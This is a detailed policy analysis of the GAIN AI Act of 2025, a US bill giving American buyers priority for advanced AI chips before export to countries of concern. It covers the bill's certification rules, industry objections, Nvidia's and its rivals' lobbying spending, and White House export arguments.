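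In late October Banks rewrote the text again to target arms-embargoed countries. Moolenaar introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) on 31 October with Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat. Banks followed on 6 November with the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), whose sponsors included Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader. This is the latest Senate text and the fairest one to judge the objections against. A month later, negotiators left the whole proposal out of the defence act.

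| Provision | Banks–Warren amendment, 2 September | Senate bill, 6 November |
|---|---|---|
| Where a seller needs a licence | Every country outside three lists of partners | Countries of concern, and companies anywhere with headquarters or an ultimate parent there |
| Where the certification applies | Countries under a comprehensive arms embargo, and hosts of facilities linked to them | All of the above, with countries of concern now meaning arms-embargoed and similar countries, plus Hong Kong and Macau |
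| Chips covered | Any chip above the thresholds | Only chips designed or marketed for data centres |
| Notice to American buyers | Must state price and quantity | No duty to publish customers, contract terms, delivery dates or prices |
| Definition of a backlog | None | Documented American orders that the seller cannot fill in a normal time |
| How far ahead the seller must look | No limit | 12 months |
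| Role of the 4,800 score | Non-binding advice to refuse licences | One of the thresholds for coverage |

In Bloomberg Government's *Senator Bucking Nvidia Opposition Tightens AI Chip Export Bill* (2025), Banks said, "we've made it stronger in a lot of ways". The rule on parent companies did make the bill stronger. A data centre in Singapore owned by a Beijing company would count as a Chinese buyer, so the company could not avoid the certification by ordering through a subsidiary. Most of the other changes made the bill easier on sellers.

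### What a seller would have to certify

Under the November bill, a company applying for a licence to sell a covered chip to a country of concern would have to certify four things:

1. **Americans had a right of first refusal.** The seller must publish a notice and give American buyers at least 15 business days to respond. Anyone who asks to buy some or all of the chips, and takes "material steps" to complete the purchase within another 15 business days, comes ahead of the foreign buyer.
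2. **There is no backlog.** No American customer may have an overdue order for the same chip, or for a comparable one that relies on a similar production process, infrastructure or supply. Only a documented order with a quantity, a price and a delivery time counts.
3. **The sale should not create a backlog.** The seller must not be able to "reasonably foresee" that the sale will cause one within 12 months, or reduce critical production capacity for American customers.
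4. **Foreign buyers are not getting a better deal.** The seller must not offer them prices or terms that it denies to Americans.

BIS would have to refuse any licence application that lacked the certification. It would review the others in the ordinary way and could still refuse them. BIS would have 90 days to write detailed rules, including penalties for false statements, but it could not choose which American customer came first.

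Under the bill, an American company that qualified as a "trusted United States person" could also send chips to its own data centres abroad, outside the countries of concern, without the licences that BIS's rules now require. It would have to keep most of its covered computing power in the United States, limit ownership from countries of concern to 10% and accept annual checks. Large cloud companies would gain from this exemption, which may help explain why Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill.

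### Following a Chinese order through the bill

Take the H20 and the H200, two chips from the same Nvidia generation. The H20 can perform about 148 trillion multiply-accumulate steps a second on 8-bit numbers, and the H200 about 989.5 trillion. The formula for total processing power gives:

**H20: 2 × 148 × 8 = 2,368**

**H200: 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832**

The H200 scores far above 4,800, so the November bill covers it. The H20, which scores 2,368, falls just short of two other thresholds in the bill. The first is a score of at least 2,400 with a performance density of 1.6. The second is a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The H20's processor measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9.

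The H20 falls under the bill because of its memory speed. The bill's last threshold is 1,400 gigabytes a second, and the H20 reaches about 4,000. The sponsors had added this limit, and Nvidia had not designed the chip to avoid it.

Suppose a Chinese cloud company orders 10,000 H200s and Nvidia publishes a notice. Twelve business days later, an American start-up asks for 2,000 of the chips, and within the next three weeks it signs a contract and pays a deposit. Nvidia must give the start-up priority, which leaves 8,000 for the Chinese buyer.

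Suppose also that a university in Texas ordered 500 H200s for delivery in six months, the normal time in this example, and Nvidia now expects to take nine. That order counts as a backlog, so Nvidia cannot certify that it has none. Without the certification, BIS must refuse a licence for all 8,000 chips.

But Nvidia can easily clear the backlog by sending the university 500 chips from the Chinese batch, and then apply to export the remaining 7,500. It must still consider the next 12 months and show that the Chinese buyer is not getting better terms.

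The same order for H20s could be harder to complete. The university wants H200s, so Nvidia cannot fill its order from the Chinese batch. If BIS treats the two chips as comparable, which seems likely, Nvidia has to find 500 H200s elsewhere before it can export any H20s. In this case, the bill would make the H20 harder to sell than the H200, even though the H20 is weaker and poses less of a security risk.

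The September amendment would have given BIS the opposite guidance, though it was non-binding. BIS was to refuse H200 exports outright because of the chip's performance score, and to restrict the H20 only while American buyers were waiting for the same chip. The sponsors had dropped that guidance by November.

### Whether American customers face a shortage

Nvidia's main objection was that the bill would solve "a problem that does not exist". "We never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world," a spokesperson said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo. Nvidia said this in early September, when reports described a bill that covered every foreign buyer. The argument matters just as much for the November version, because the case for giving American buyers priority depends on their having to wait for chips.

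Supporters replied that supply was limited. In *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, MacKenzie quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), as saying that every advanced chip sold abroad "is a chip the U.S. can't use". His argument holds if chip factories are at full capacity and American buyers want the chips. If either condition fails, a sale to China may not leave American customers with fewer chips.

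There is good evidence that customers had to wait for Nvidia's chips. In late 2024 they had booked its Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*. Huang told investors on an earnings call in 2025 that "the buzz is, everything is sold out" and that AI start-ups were "really scrambling to get capacity". Transformer reported that Nvidia later said his remark was about renting chips from cloud companies, not buying them.

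That distinction is real, but it helps Nvidia only a little. Cloud companies rent out the chips they buy, so running out gives them a reason to buy more. They might still not order more if they had nowhere to put them, and in October 2025 two of the largest buyers said they faced such limits. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that her company had been short of "the space or the power" for its chips. Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, said that the bottleneck was perhaps power and might later move to chips. Both remarks appear in *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025), a critique from Brookings, a Washington think tank to which both companies donate.

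These are the most convincing statements on Nvidia's side, because the speakers were customers with no obvious reason to play down a chip shortage. But Microsoft and Amazon buy in huge quantities and can plan years ahead. Their experience is weak evidence of how easily chips could be bought by the small businesses, start-ups and universities that the September amendment was meant to help.

Experts disagreed about whether there was a chip shortage. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, an article by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argued that there was none. It quoted Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said in July 2025 that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years. But Kratsios was speaking for an administration that wanted to export more. Gregory Allen, an adviser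 at CSIS, disagreed with Howell. He told Transformer that for every Nvidia chip that TSMC, the company's Taiwanese manufacturer, had been able to make since 2022, "there are many more customers willing to buy them".

Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, suggested that long waits might be normal for advanced chips. This is a fair point, since the chips take months to make and a long wait alone does not prove that a customer lost its place to another buyer. But manufacturing time is a weaker explanation for a year's wait for Blackwell.

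### Whether a chip for China displaces one for an American

Nvidia separately claimed that selling the H20 had "no impact on our ability to supply other NVIDIA products". This is correct for any H20s that were already in a warehouse. Nobody can turn a finished H20 into an H200, and few American customers would want an H20.

For new chips, the claim is much weaker. TSMC makes the processors, which then go through advanced packaging, the step that joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. A shortage at any of these stages limits the number of finished chips. Brian McGrail, policy lead at the CAIS Action Fund, argued that Nvidia's distinction between chips for China and chips for America "doesn't make much sense", because they have the same components and come from the same factories. Nvidia could in theory use the capacity that goes to chips for China to make more Blackwell chips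 for American customers.

If Nvidia uses a production slot for an H20 that could have gone to an H200, it gets a chip with only about 15% of the H200's computing power (2,368 ÷ 15,832). The H20 also needs fast memory, which ABC News described as scarce in 2026. McGrail's argument assumes that Nvidia can switch freely between products, but switching may take months because Nvidia has to reserve manufacturing capacity and order memory in advance.

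The January 2026 rule weakened Nvidia's position further. It made sales of the H200 to China possible, and because American companies buy that chip too, Nvidia could no longer answer the bill's supporters by saying that Chinese customers were getting a different product. The rule also included a condition about American orders, which officials would have had little reason to add if they had thought those orders could not be delayed.

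On balance, the supporters were right that supply was limited, and Nvidia's "never" was too strong. It is much less certain how far sales to China lengthened waiting times for American buyers. Huang's remark and the Blackwell bookings point to heavy demand, but neither shows that any American order arrived late because Nvidia had served a Chinese customer first.

Nvidia's denial also undercuts some of its other objections. If no American buyer is waiting, the company can truthfully certify that it has no backlog, and most sales can go ahead after a few weeks' notice. If American buyers are waiting, Nvidia can sell the chips to them. The bill would cost Nvidia most if Chinese buyers would pay much more than American ones, or if Nvidia permanently lost customers in China.

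### The Diffusion Rule and "doomer science fiction"

Nvidia objected that the GAIN AI Act would bring back the earlier AI Diffusion Rule, which the company called "a self-defeating policy, based on doomer science fiction" that "should not be revived". A "doomer" is someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. News reports often misapply the phrase "doomer science fiction" to the bill itself.

This was a reasonable complaint about the version of the bill described in the first reports. A bill that put every foreign buyer behind every American one would have affected even more countries than the Diffusion Rule, which exempted 18 partners. The September amendments still required licences for much of the world. In October, CSIS also compared the version the Senate had passed to the Diffusion Rule.

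The comparison with the old rule fits the November bill much less well. The bill covers "about two dozen countries", according to Brookings, and companies with owners there. It does not cap how much computing power a country can buy. One part does resemble the old rule. CSIS lists keeping at least half of AI chip production for domestic users among the rule's aims, and the bill requires trusted companies to keep most of their computing power at home. But that requirement applies only to companies that want an exemption from licence requirements.

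The "science fiction" complaint is even less relevant to the bill. Some groups that support the bill, such as the CAIS Action Fund, worry about AI catastrophe, but the reasons given in the September amendment are long waits for American customers and sales to embargoed countries. Neither reason depends on believing that the danger from advanced AI is real.

### Whether companies could comply

The most detailed objections came from the SIA. In a letter to congressional leaders on 5 September, its president, Neuffer (2025), wrote that it would be "virtually impossible" for any company to make the certification. He was writing about the Senate's draft defence act and the House amendment, and several of his complaints were justified at the time:

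- **Normal production times could count as a backlog.** The September amendments did not define the word, so an order placed last week might have been enough. The November bill counts only documented orders that the seller cannot fill within standard lead times.
- **One American could block a sale indefinitely by expressing interest.** A buyer now has 15 business days to respond and 15 more to act, and BIS must write rules for requests that buyers do not make in good faith.
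- **Sellers would have to publish confidential information.** The September notice had to state price and quantity. Under the November bill nobody has to publish prices, contract terms, delivery schedules or customers' names.
- **The bill reached gaming chips and more than 140 new countries.** The later text covers data-centre products and countries of concern.

Neuffer's objection that the bill would freeze outdated thresholds still applied. BIS could not change the definition of an advanced chip for 36 months, and after that it could only add new thresholds. AI chips improve so quickly that nearly every data-centre chip would soon count as advanced, including ones that no longer gave China any advantage.

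He also complained about transfers within a company. The November text exempts products made exclusively for internal use, which helps a cloud company that designs its own chips. The exemption might not help Nvidia if engineers at one of its China offices needed a chip that Nvidia also sold.

When the drafters made the notice less revealing in the November bill, they left out the price an American buyer must pay. The September version required the buyer to accept the terms in the notice, apart from quantity. Under the November bill, if a Chinese company offers $40,000 for a chip and an American offers $30,000, it is unclear whether Nvidia must prefer the American. BIS would have to settle this in its regulations, and its decision would determine how much the bill cost sellers.

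"Virtually impossible" was too strong a description of the later text. The January 2026 rule requires less, since it has no public notice or right of first refusal, but it includes a similar promise, which shows that the government thinks a seller can judge whether exports will delay its American customers.

### Whether foreign buyers would go elsewhere

Nvidia and its allies said that restrictions would push customers to foreign suppliers. American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context* warned that the bill could help foreign competitors by limiting American companies' access to profitable markets. Writing for CSIS, Howell argued that Chinese chipmakers were expanding rapidly and would soon compete with American ones around the world. He quoted White House adviser David Sacks, who feared that developing countries might be using Huawei's systems within five years.

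The November bill does not cover most of those countries. A buyer in Kenya or Indonesia with no Chinese owner would not have to wait for an American buyer to decline the chips. The objection is stronger for China, where a customer who loses an order to an American buyer may turn to Huawei, which can use the income to improve its products.

How quickly that would happen depends on how good the Chinese chips are. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that China's best AI chips were "much less capable than America's" and falling further behind, partly because of export controls. If so, Chinese companies have a strong reason to keep buying from Nvidia when they can.

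The best of the critiques was an article on the November bills that Brookings published in December 2025. It argued first that a buyer who knows an American can step in at the last minute has less reason to spend months negotiating, and may offer less. The article also warned that foreign chipmakers could use the public notices to win business from American ones.

The rewritten bill still put negotiations at risk, because a Chinese company planning a data centre needs to know that its chips will arrive. The argument about the notices is less persuasive, because they need not reveal the customer or the price. A rival would learn only that Nvidia wanted to sell some chips in a country of concern, which the rival could probably guess.

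The bill would also delay exports. The notice period lasts at least three weeks, and a second deadline for an American buyer can extend this to six, before the licence review of up to 90 days begins. CSIS warned that paperwork might slow deliveries to Americans as well. That is unlikely under the November bill, since a domestic sale needs no licence.

### How long is a normal wait?

Brookings also called the bill's language vague. A company might honestly predict that a sale would cause no backlog, but officials could still blame it a year later if demand had risen. The bill gave sellers some protection by limiting the test to what they could "reasonably foresee" from information they had, but that information included what they told investors. If Huang said on an earnings call that everything was sold out, BIS could question Nvidia's certification that its exports would cause no backlog.

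The definition of a backlog is harder to fix. It depends on "commercially standard" lead times, and in a shortage long waits become standard. Suppose Nvidia normally delivers in six months, but demand grows and every customer has to wait a year. If BIS keeps six months as the standard, nearly every American order is overdue and Nvidia can export nothing to China. If BIS accepts a year, there is no backlog, even though customers are waiting twice as long as before. The bill's effect in a shortage, when its supporters most wanted it to help, would therefore depend on which standard an official chose.

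This gives Nvidia a fair reason to worry about how BIS might apply the law. It should have worried the bill's supporters too, because an administration that favoured exports could choose the longer period and leave them with little more than the public notice.

### Protectionism and security

Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025) describes the September version of the bill, which required sellers to promise that foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with American companies abroad. That clause was hard to defend on security grounds, and the November bill does not contain it. But critics can still call the bill protectionist. Howell complained in a CSIS piece that it would ration less advanced chips in favour of American buyers, whether or not those chips threatened national security.

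The sponsors hardly disputed this. Warren said she did not want American customers to "wait in line behind China's tech giants", and Banks presented the bill as an "America First" measure. In a shortage, giving Americans priority would also leave China with fewer chips, so the two aims could support each other.

When supply is plentiful, giving American buyers priority doesn't by itself keep chips from China. If no American wanted a batch of H200s, Nvidia could make every promise in the certification, and the November bill would give BIS no new reason to refuse the sale, however useful the chips might be to China's military.

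## Who lobbied, through which groups, and at what cost

Nvidia reported spending $4.97 million on federal lobbying in 2025, about seven times as much as in 2024. Senator Banks attributed this spending to a campaign against his bill, but no public record shows how much Nvidia spent on any one bill.

### What a disclosure report shows

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company that employs its own lobbyists must file a disclosure report every quarter. The report gives the company's total lobbying spending to the nearest $10,000. It also lists, under broad headings such as trade or defence, the issues and bills the lobbyists worked on, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and their names and past government jobs. Outside lobbying firms file a separate report for each client, with the fee they received.

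In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Nvidia (2026) gave a total of $1.29 million and used five headings. It named bills only under trade:

- the Chip Security Act,
- the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip sales to China,
- the Remote Access Security Act, which deals with the use of controlled chips from abroad, and
- the next defence act.

The other headings covered subjects such as energy, quantum computing and workforce training. Nvidia did not have to divide the total among the headings, so it could have spent most of the money on the Chip Security Act or very little. Companies also don't have to state on the form whether they supported or opposed a bill, or which officials their lobbyists met.

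Lobbying filings often omit executives because the law counts someone as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their working time for the client on lobbying over three months. Nvidia listed neither Jensen Huang nor its general counsel, Tim Teter. The Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* reported that Huang met President Trump and Republican senators in December 2025, but the company's filings do not disclose those meetings. Huang also has a seat on the White House's AI advisory council, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

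The reports also come out late. Companies file about three weeks after a quarter ends, so when negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act in early December 2025, the latest reports covered July to September. The public had to wait until January to see what Nvidia had spent in the weeks before that decision.

### Nvidia's spending by quarter

| Period | Nvidia's reported spending |
|---|---|
| 2024, whole year | About $0.7 million |
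| January–March 2025 | About $1 million (what remains of the year's total) |
| April–June 2025 | $620,000 |
| July–September 2025 | $1.9 million |
| October–December 2025 | $1.44 million or $1.46 million |
| January–March 2026 | $1.29 million |
| April–June 2026 | $1.25 million |
| July–September 2026 | Part of a combined $7.5 million with OpenAI and Anthropic |

The 2024 figure comes from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which put Nvidia's 2025 spending at seven times its 2024 spending. The 2025 total of $4.97 million is from Pritchard's *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (2026). The figures for the second and third quarters of 2025 are from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Quiver Quantitative, a site that tracks filings, published two totals for the last quarter of 2025, probably because Nvidia corrected its first report.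 The figure for the second quarter of 2026 is from Issue One.

The estimate for early 2025 is rough. It looks high for a quarter when Nvidia listed only two lobbyists, and the company may have revised its figure for another quarter after Axios published the numbers.

The combined total comes from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), published by the reporting arm of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. POGO found that the three companies had spent 23% more than in the previous quarter, which implies about $6.1 million for April to June. But the companies' own totals for those months add up to only $4.42 million. POGO may have counted some money twice by adding the outside firms' reports to the companies' own, which are already supposed to include payments to those firms.

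Nvidia's lobbying spending tripled in the third quarter of 2025, when Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act. The timing fits a campaign against the bill, but Nvidia also had reason to lobby the administration, which was deciding that summer whether to let it sell the H20 to China.

The bills Nvidia named also changed during the year. Nvidia's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the first quarter names no bill but lists BIS rule 00636, the AI Diffusion Rule. By the third quarter Nvidia was naming the Chip Security Act and the defence act, "including S.A. 3505", a Senate amendment identified only by number. It used nearly the same words in the fourth quarter. Neither trade entry contains the phrase "GAIN AI Act", so a search for the bill by name would miss it.

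### The lobbyists and the outside firms

Nvidia had two registered in-house lobbyists in early 2025 and five by the autumn, drawn from both parties' offices. Zachary Isakowitz had been legislative director for Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export controls. David Shahoulian had been a chief counsel for House Democrats on the Judiciary Committee, and Flynn Rico-Johnson had worked for two Democratic members of Congress. Stewart Barber, who had been at Nvidia since the start of the year, once worked in the Trump White House. She had also worked for the SIA, according to a biography on the website of SEMI, a trade association for companies that supply chip factories.

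Nvidia also hired outside firms, and the public database shows that at least two registered in August 2025, the month Banks introduced his bill. BGR Government Affairs (2026) reported $120,000 from Nvidia for the last quarter of 2025 and assigned five lobbyists, two of whom had worked for Senator Roger Wicker, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, which writes the Senate's defence bill. Those two were well placed to discuss a provision in that bill, but BGR described its work only as advice and advocacy on semiconductor trade and AI.

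The Vogel Group (2025) reported $40,000 for the third quarter, also with five lobbyists. Under defence, it wrote that no specific legislation was pending "in 2025 Q1". Nvidia had used the same sentence in its first-quarter report, and the Vogel Group apparently copied it without updating the date. By the third quarter, both chambers were considering defence bills.

Congress.wiki lists a third firm, the Nickles Group, and records $320,000 of lobbying for Nvidia across four reports, with chip security laws among the subjects. Quiver Quantitative also records an $80,000 report for the third quarter of 2025 that listed both chambers' defence bills in connection with AI. It does not name the firm, but the fee matches the average of those four reports.

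### Senator Banks's $5 million

Banks has said that Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia reported spending almost exactly that amount on all its lobbying in 2025, but the bill did not exist until August. The company reported about $3.4 million for the second half of the year, which also covered work on the Chip Security Act, export licences and matters unrelated to China. Based on these reports, Nvidia spent at most $3.4 million on the GAIN AI Act, and probably much less.

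The claim about dozens of lobbyists has a similar basis. CBS News counted 34, up from four in 2022, according to *Brian Mast* (Turner, 2026), which summarizes the CBS report. Issue One, however, wrote in July 2026 that Nvidia had no federal lobbyists four years earlier. Turner described the 34 as Nvidia's "lobbying staff", but Nvidia's own reports listed only five people, so most of the others must have worked for outside firms. Lobbyists at these firms usually have many clients, and a firm may list someone who made only a few calls.

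Nvidia's team was still small by the standards of the largest technology companies. Issue One counted 111 lobbyists for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and 86 for Meta in the second quarter of 2026. Nvidia, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta together paid 324 lobbyists that quarter, 31 of whom represented at least two of the six companies. Microsoft and Nvidia had taken opposite sides on the GAIN AI Act, so a firm with both as clients would have had a conflict.

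### Tim Teter and the $10.5 million

On 1 December, CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reported that Teter had helped run a "nearly $10.5 million" effort to preserve the industry's sales to China and had helped direct lobbying at the SIA, where he had long been a board member. The SIA's own lobbying budget was much smaller than $10.5 million. Turner put its 2025 spending at $1.8 million, including $250,000 for outside firms. That total was a record for the group but less than Nvidia spent in the third quarter alone.

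Adding the two organisations together does not produce the CBS total either:

**Nvidia $4.97 million + SIA $1.8 million = $6.77 million**

Pritchard found nothing in the filings to account for the remaining $3.7 million or so. CBS may have included Nvidia's 2026 spending, though this is only a guess. Nvidia reported $2.54 million for the first half of that year, and a third quarter of about $1.2 million, close to its recent average, would account for the difference. Any sum of this kind may also count some money twice, since part of Nvidia's membership dues pays for the SIA's lobbying and Nvidia may have included that part in its own total.

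The larger problem is that the $10.5 million, even if CBS added the figures correctly, covers everything Nvidia and the SIA lobbied on. The SIA's subjects also include taxes, research funding and workforce policy, so the two must have spent less than that on lobbying about sales to China.

The evidence about Teter himself is better. He was a litigator at the law firm Cooley for more than two decades before he joined Nvidia in January 2017, according to *Tim Teter*, a short biography from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA). Three people who knew about his communications told CBS that he spoke to senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day. A former SIA official said that Teter had co-opted the group to lobby against stricter controls. Another former trade-group official called him an "aggressive attack dog" who came to dominate the association.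 CBS did not name its sources, and former colleagues may have grudges, but several gave similar accounts.

As general counsel, Teter also had formal authority over Nvidia's lobbying. The company's public engagement policy requires employees to get approval from government relations and the legal department, including the general counsel, before they lobby any government or commit the company to a trade association. In June 2026 Nvidia hired Bruce Andrews, who had run government affairs at Intel and held a senior post at the Commerce Department under President Obama. He reports to Teter, according to *NVIDIA Hires Former Intel Executive Bruce Andrews To Lead Government Affairs* (Chowdhry, 2026).

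Nvidia did not list Teter as a lobbyist, even though he may have spoken to officials several times a day. If the calls were short, they might have taken up less than a fifth of his time. Some might not count as lobbying, for example if they concerned a confidential licence application. The filings do not show whether he should have registered.

The SIA had reason to oppose both bills without any pressure from Teter, because many of its members sell to China and AMD would have faced the same duties as Nvidia. "Co-opted" may therefore still be too strong a word. Teter may have made the group more aggressive or focused it more on export controls. Chris McGuire, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the SIA "a very vocal advocate on loosening controls".

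### How the opponents divided the work

Executives dealt with the most senior officials. Teter called Lutnick, and Huang met with the president. Such access costs little compared with a large lobbying staff, which may help explain why Axios (2025) found that Nvidia was "securing major wins in Washington" while spending less than other technology giants. Nvidia's registered lobbyists handled much of the other contact with government. In early 2026 they contacted both chambers of Congress, the Commerce, Treasury, Energy and Defense departments, and several White House offices. The outside firms supplied lobbyists who had been aides to particular members, as BGR did with Wicker.

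Trade groups could object on behalf of a whole industry. The SIA opposed both bills and joined TechNet and others in the July 2025 letter against the Chip Security Act. Nvidia also belonged to TechNet. Under Nvidia's policy, belonging to a trade group, or even having a seat on its board, does not mean that Nvidia agrees with the group's positions. That disclaimer is reasonable for most members, but it is less convincing for the SIA if Teter helped direct the group's lobbying.

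In a shareholder resolution published by ICCR, a coalition of investors, shareholders urged Nvidia to disclose more about its lobbying, including its payments to trade groups. They pointed out that Intel, Qualcomm, Cisco and Salesforce each publish an annual report on the trade-group payments that go towards lobbying. A similar report from Nvidia would show how much of the Semiconductor Industry Association's budget Nvidia provided.

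Nvidia's spokespeople supplied the most quotable public lines, such as "doomer science fiction". Commentators made longer arguments in articles for think tanks like CSIS and the American Action Forum. These commentators often agreed with Nvidia, but that is not evidence that Nvidia paid them, and lobbying reports do not normally list donations to think tanks. Donations also do not reliably predict a think tank's opinions. Brookings, for example, criticised a bill that two of its donors, Microsoft and Amazon, supported.

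### Where companies and groups stood

| Company or group | Position | Main interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Opposed both bills | Sells AI chips abroad, including to China |
| AMD | Lobbied on the Chip Security Act; its report did not have to give a side | Sells AI chips abroad, including to China |
| SIA | Opposed both bills | Represents chip companies |
| TechNet | Opposed the Chip Security Act | Represents technology companies, including Nvidia |
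| Microsoft and Amazon | Supported the GAIN AI Act | Buy Nvidia's chips and compete with Chinese cloud companies |
| Anthropic | Lobbied on the GAIN AI Act; favours tighter chip controls | Needs large amounts of computing and competes with Chinese AI developers |
| GeoComply | Supported the Chip Security Act | Sells location-checking services |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Supported the GAIN AI Act | Campaigns for AI regulation |
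| CAIS Action Fund | Supported both bills | Campaigns on risks from advanced AI |

AMD attracted much less attention than Nvidia, but it spent about as much on lobbying in the middle of 2025. It reported $1.1 million for the second quarter and $1.5 million for the third, a total of $2.6 million, compared with Nvidia's $2.52 million. AMD also lobbied on outbound investment and the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories. SEMI's members had less at stake in the two bills, since most sell machines and materials and the bills covered finished AI chips and computers containing them.

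The technology industry was most clearly divided over the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia lobbied against the bill, while Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, wanted it. The bill would have protected their access to chips against Chinese rivals, according to *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg story published by Transport Topics.

### What the supporters spent

Supporters of the GAIN AI Act had far larger lobbying budgets than its opponents. Amazon spent $17.89 million on lobbying in 2025 and Microsoft spent $9.36 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Their combined spending was about five and a half times Nvidia's. In the third quarter, when the bill was moving through the Senate, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic together reported about $7.4 million, while Nvidia and AMD reported $3.4 million.

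These totals are an even poorer measure of lobbying on the bill than Nvidia's, because Amazon and Microsoft also lobby on privacy, digital taxes, copyright and much else. Chip exports may have been a minor item for both. Banks's method would imply that Amazon and Microsoft, which were on his side, spent more than $27 million promoting the GAIN AI Act, which is plainly wrong.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, is easier to compare with Nvidia because it began lobbying only in March 2024 and lobbies on fewer subjects. It spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025, about $920,000 in the second and $1 million in the third, when it lobbied on the GAIN AI Act by name and on export controls at BIS. Its spending rose to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and to $1.97 million in the second.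 Its total for the half-year was $3.57 million, about $1 million more than Nvidia's. Export controls were still among its main issues, alongside cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

Anthropic argues for chip controls on security grounds, but it also has a commercial reason to want them. Chinese developers with fewer chips are weaker competitors, and chips not sold to China may become available to the cloud companies that supply Anthropic. Amazon, another corporate ally of the bill, supplies computing to Anthropic and is a major investor in it, so the two companies' interests were closely connected.

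The advocacy groups, which sell neither chips nor AI models, supplied much of the public argument for the bill. In September 2025, supporters urged Senate leaders to advance it. One called it "a measured, technical, and time-sensitive solution", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025).

Their funding is harder to trace than Nvidia's because US law lets such advocacy groups keep their donors secret, but some connections to the AI industry are known. The Center for AI Safety, the research organisation linked to the CAIS Action Fund, has received several million dollars from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation also helps lead Public First Action, a separate campaign group to which Anthropic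 announced a $20 million donation in February 2026.

These connections give opponents a fair reason to ask whose interests the groups serve, just as Teter's board seat does for the SIA. But they do not show that Anthropic or Moskovitz decided what the groups said about chips. Both groups also campaign for limits on AI companies, including rules that would bind Anthropic.

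## White House support and the removal of the GAIN AI Act from the defence act

Nvidia's most useful ally against the GAIN AI Act was David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI. He already believed that the United States should sell its chips widely, and from September 2025 he pressed senators to remove the act from the defence bill.

### The case for selling widely

Sacks and Nvidia both spoke of an American "technology stack", meaning the layers of products that AI depends on, from chips and the software that runs on them to AI models and applications. Developers write programs for one maker's chips, and switching to another's takes time and money, so a country that builds on American chips has a reason to keep buying them. Each sale may also take revenue from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

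Sacks said officials should ask of every export control, "does this help the American tech stack dominate the world?", according to CSIS. He told an industry audience that if Huawei had 80% of the market in five years, "that means we lost", CIO Dive reported. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025), Nvidia said America "cannot repeat 5G", comparing AI chips to mobile networks, where Chinese companies had overtaken Western ones.

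The argument for selling chips outside China is about market share. In Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition*, Sacks said the United States would regret restricting sales to the rest of the world, but he saw "good arguments" for keeping leading-edge chips from China.

The administration argued that sales to China would create dependence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC on 15 July 2025 that the United States would sell China only its "fourth best" chips. According to Quartz, he said it would stay "one step ahead of what they can build" so that Chinese companies kept buying. He wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*).

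The argument is stronger for exports to other countries than for exports to China. Vivek Chilukuri, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote in its *Noteworthy* (2025) that Huawei often won 4G and 5G contracts because it offered financing, equipment and support in one package. That is a good reason for American companies to offer such packages too, which the White House planned to encourage, but it does little to justify selling chips to Chinese companies, which could use them to compete for the same foreign customers.

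### The objections to making China dependent

John Moolenaar, the Republican who later sponsored the GAIN AI Act in the House, wrote to Lutnick three days after the CNBC interview and argued that Huawei could not replace the chips Nvidia was not allowed to sell. According to the letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), a senior Commerce official had told Congress that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, while American AI companies were expected to deploy more than 14 million. If those figures were right, many Chinese companies that could not buy an H20 would not be able to get a Huawei chip instead.

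Sacks thought that the Biden administration had underestimated how many chips China could make. Later estimates support Moolenaar. Feith told senators in June 2026 that Huawei would probably produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips that year, against 6.89 million for the United States. That is 0.9% to 2.3% of American output. The estimates come from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours tight controls, but only a very large error would change the conclusion.

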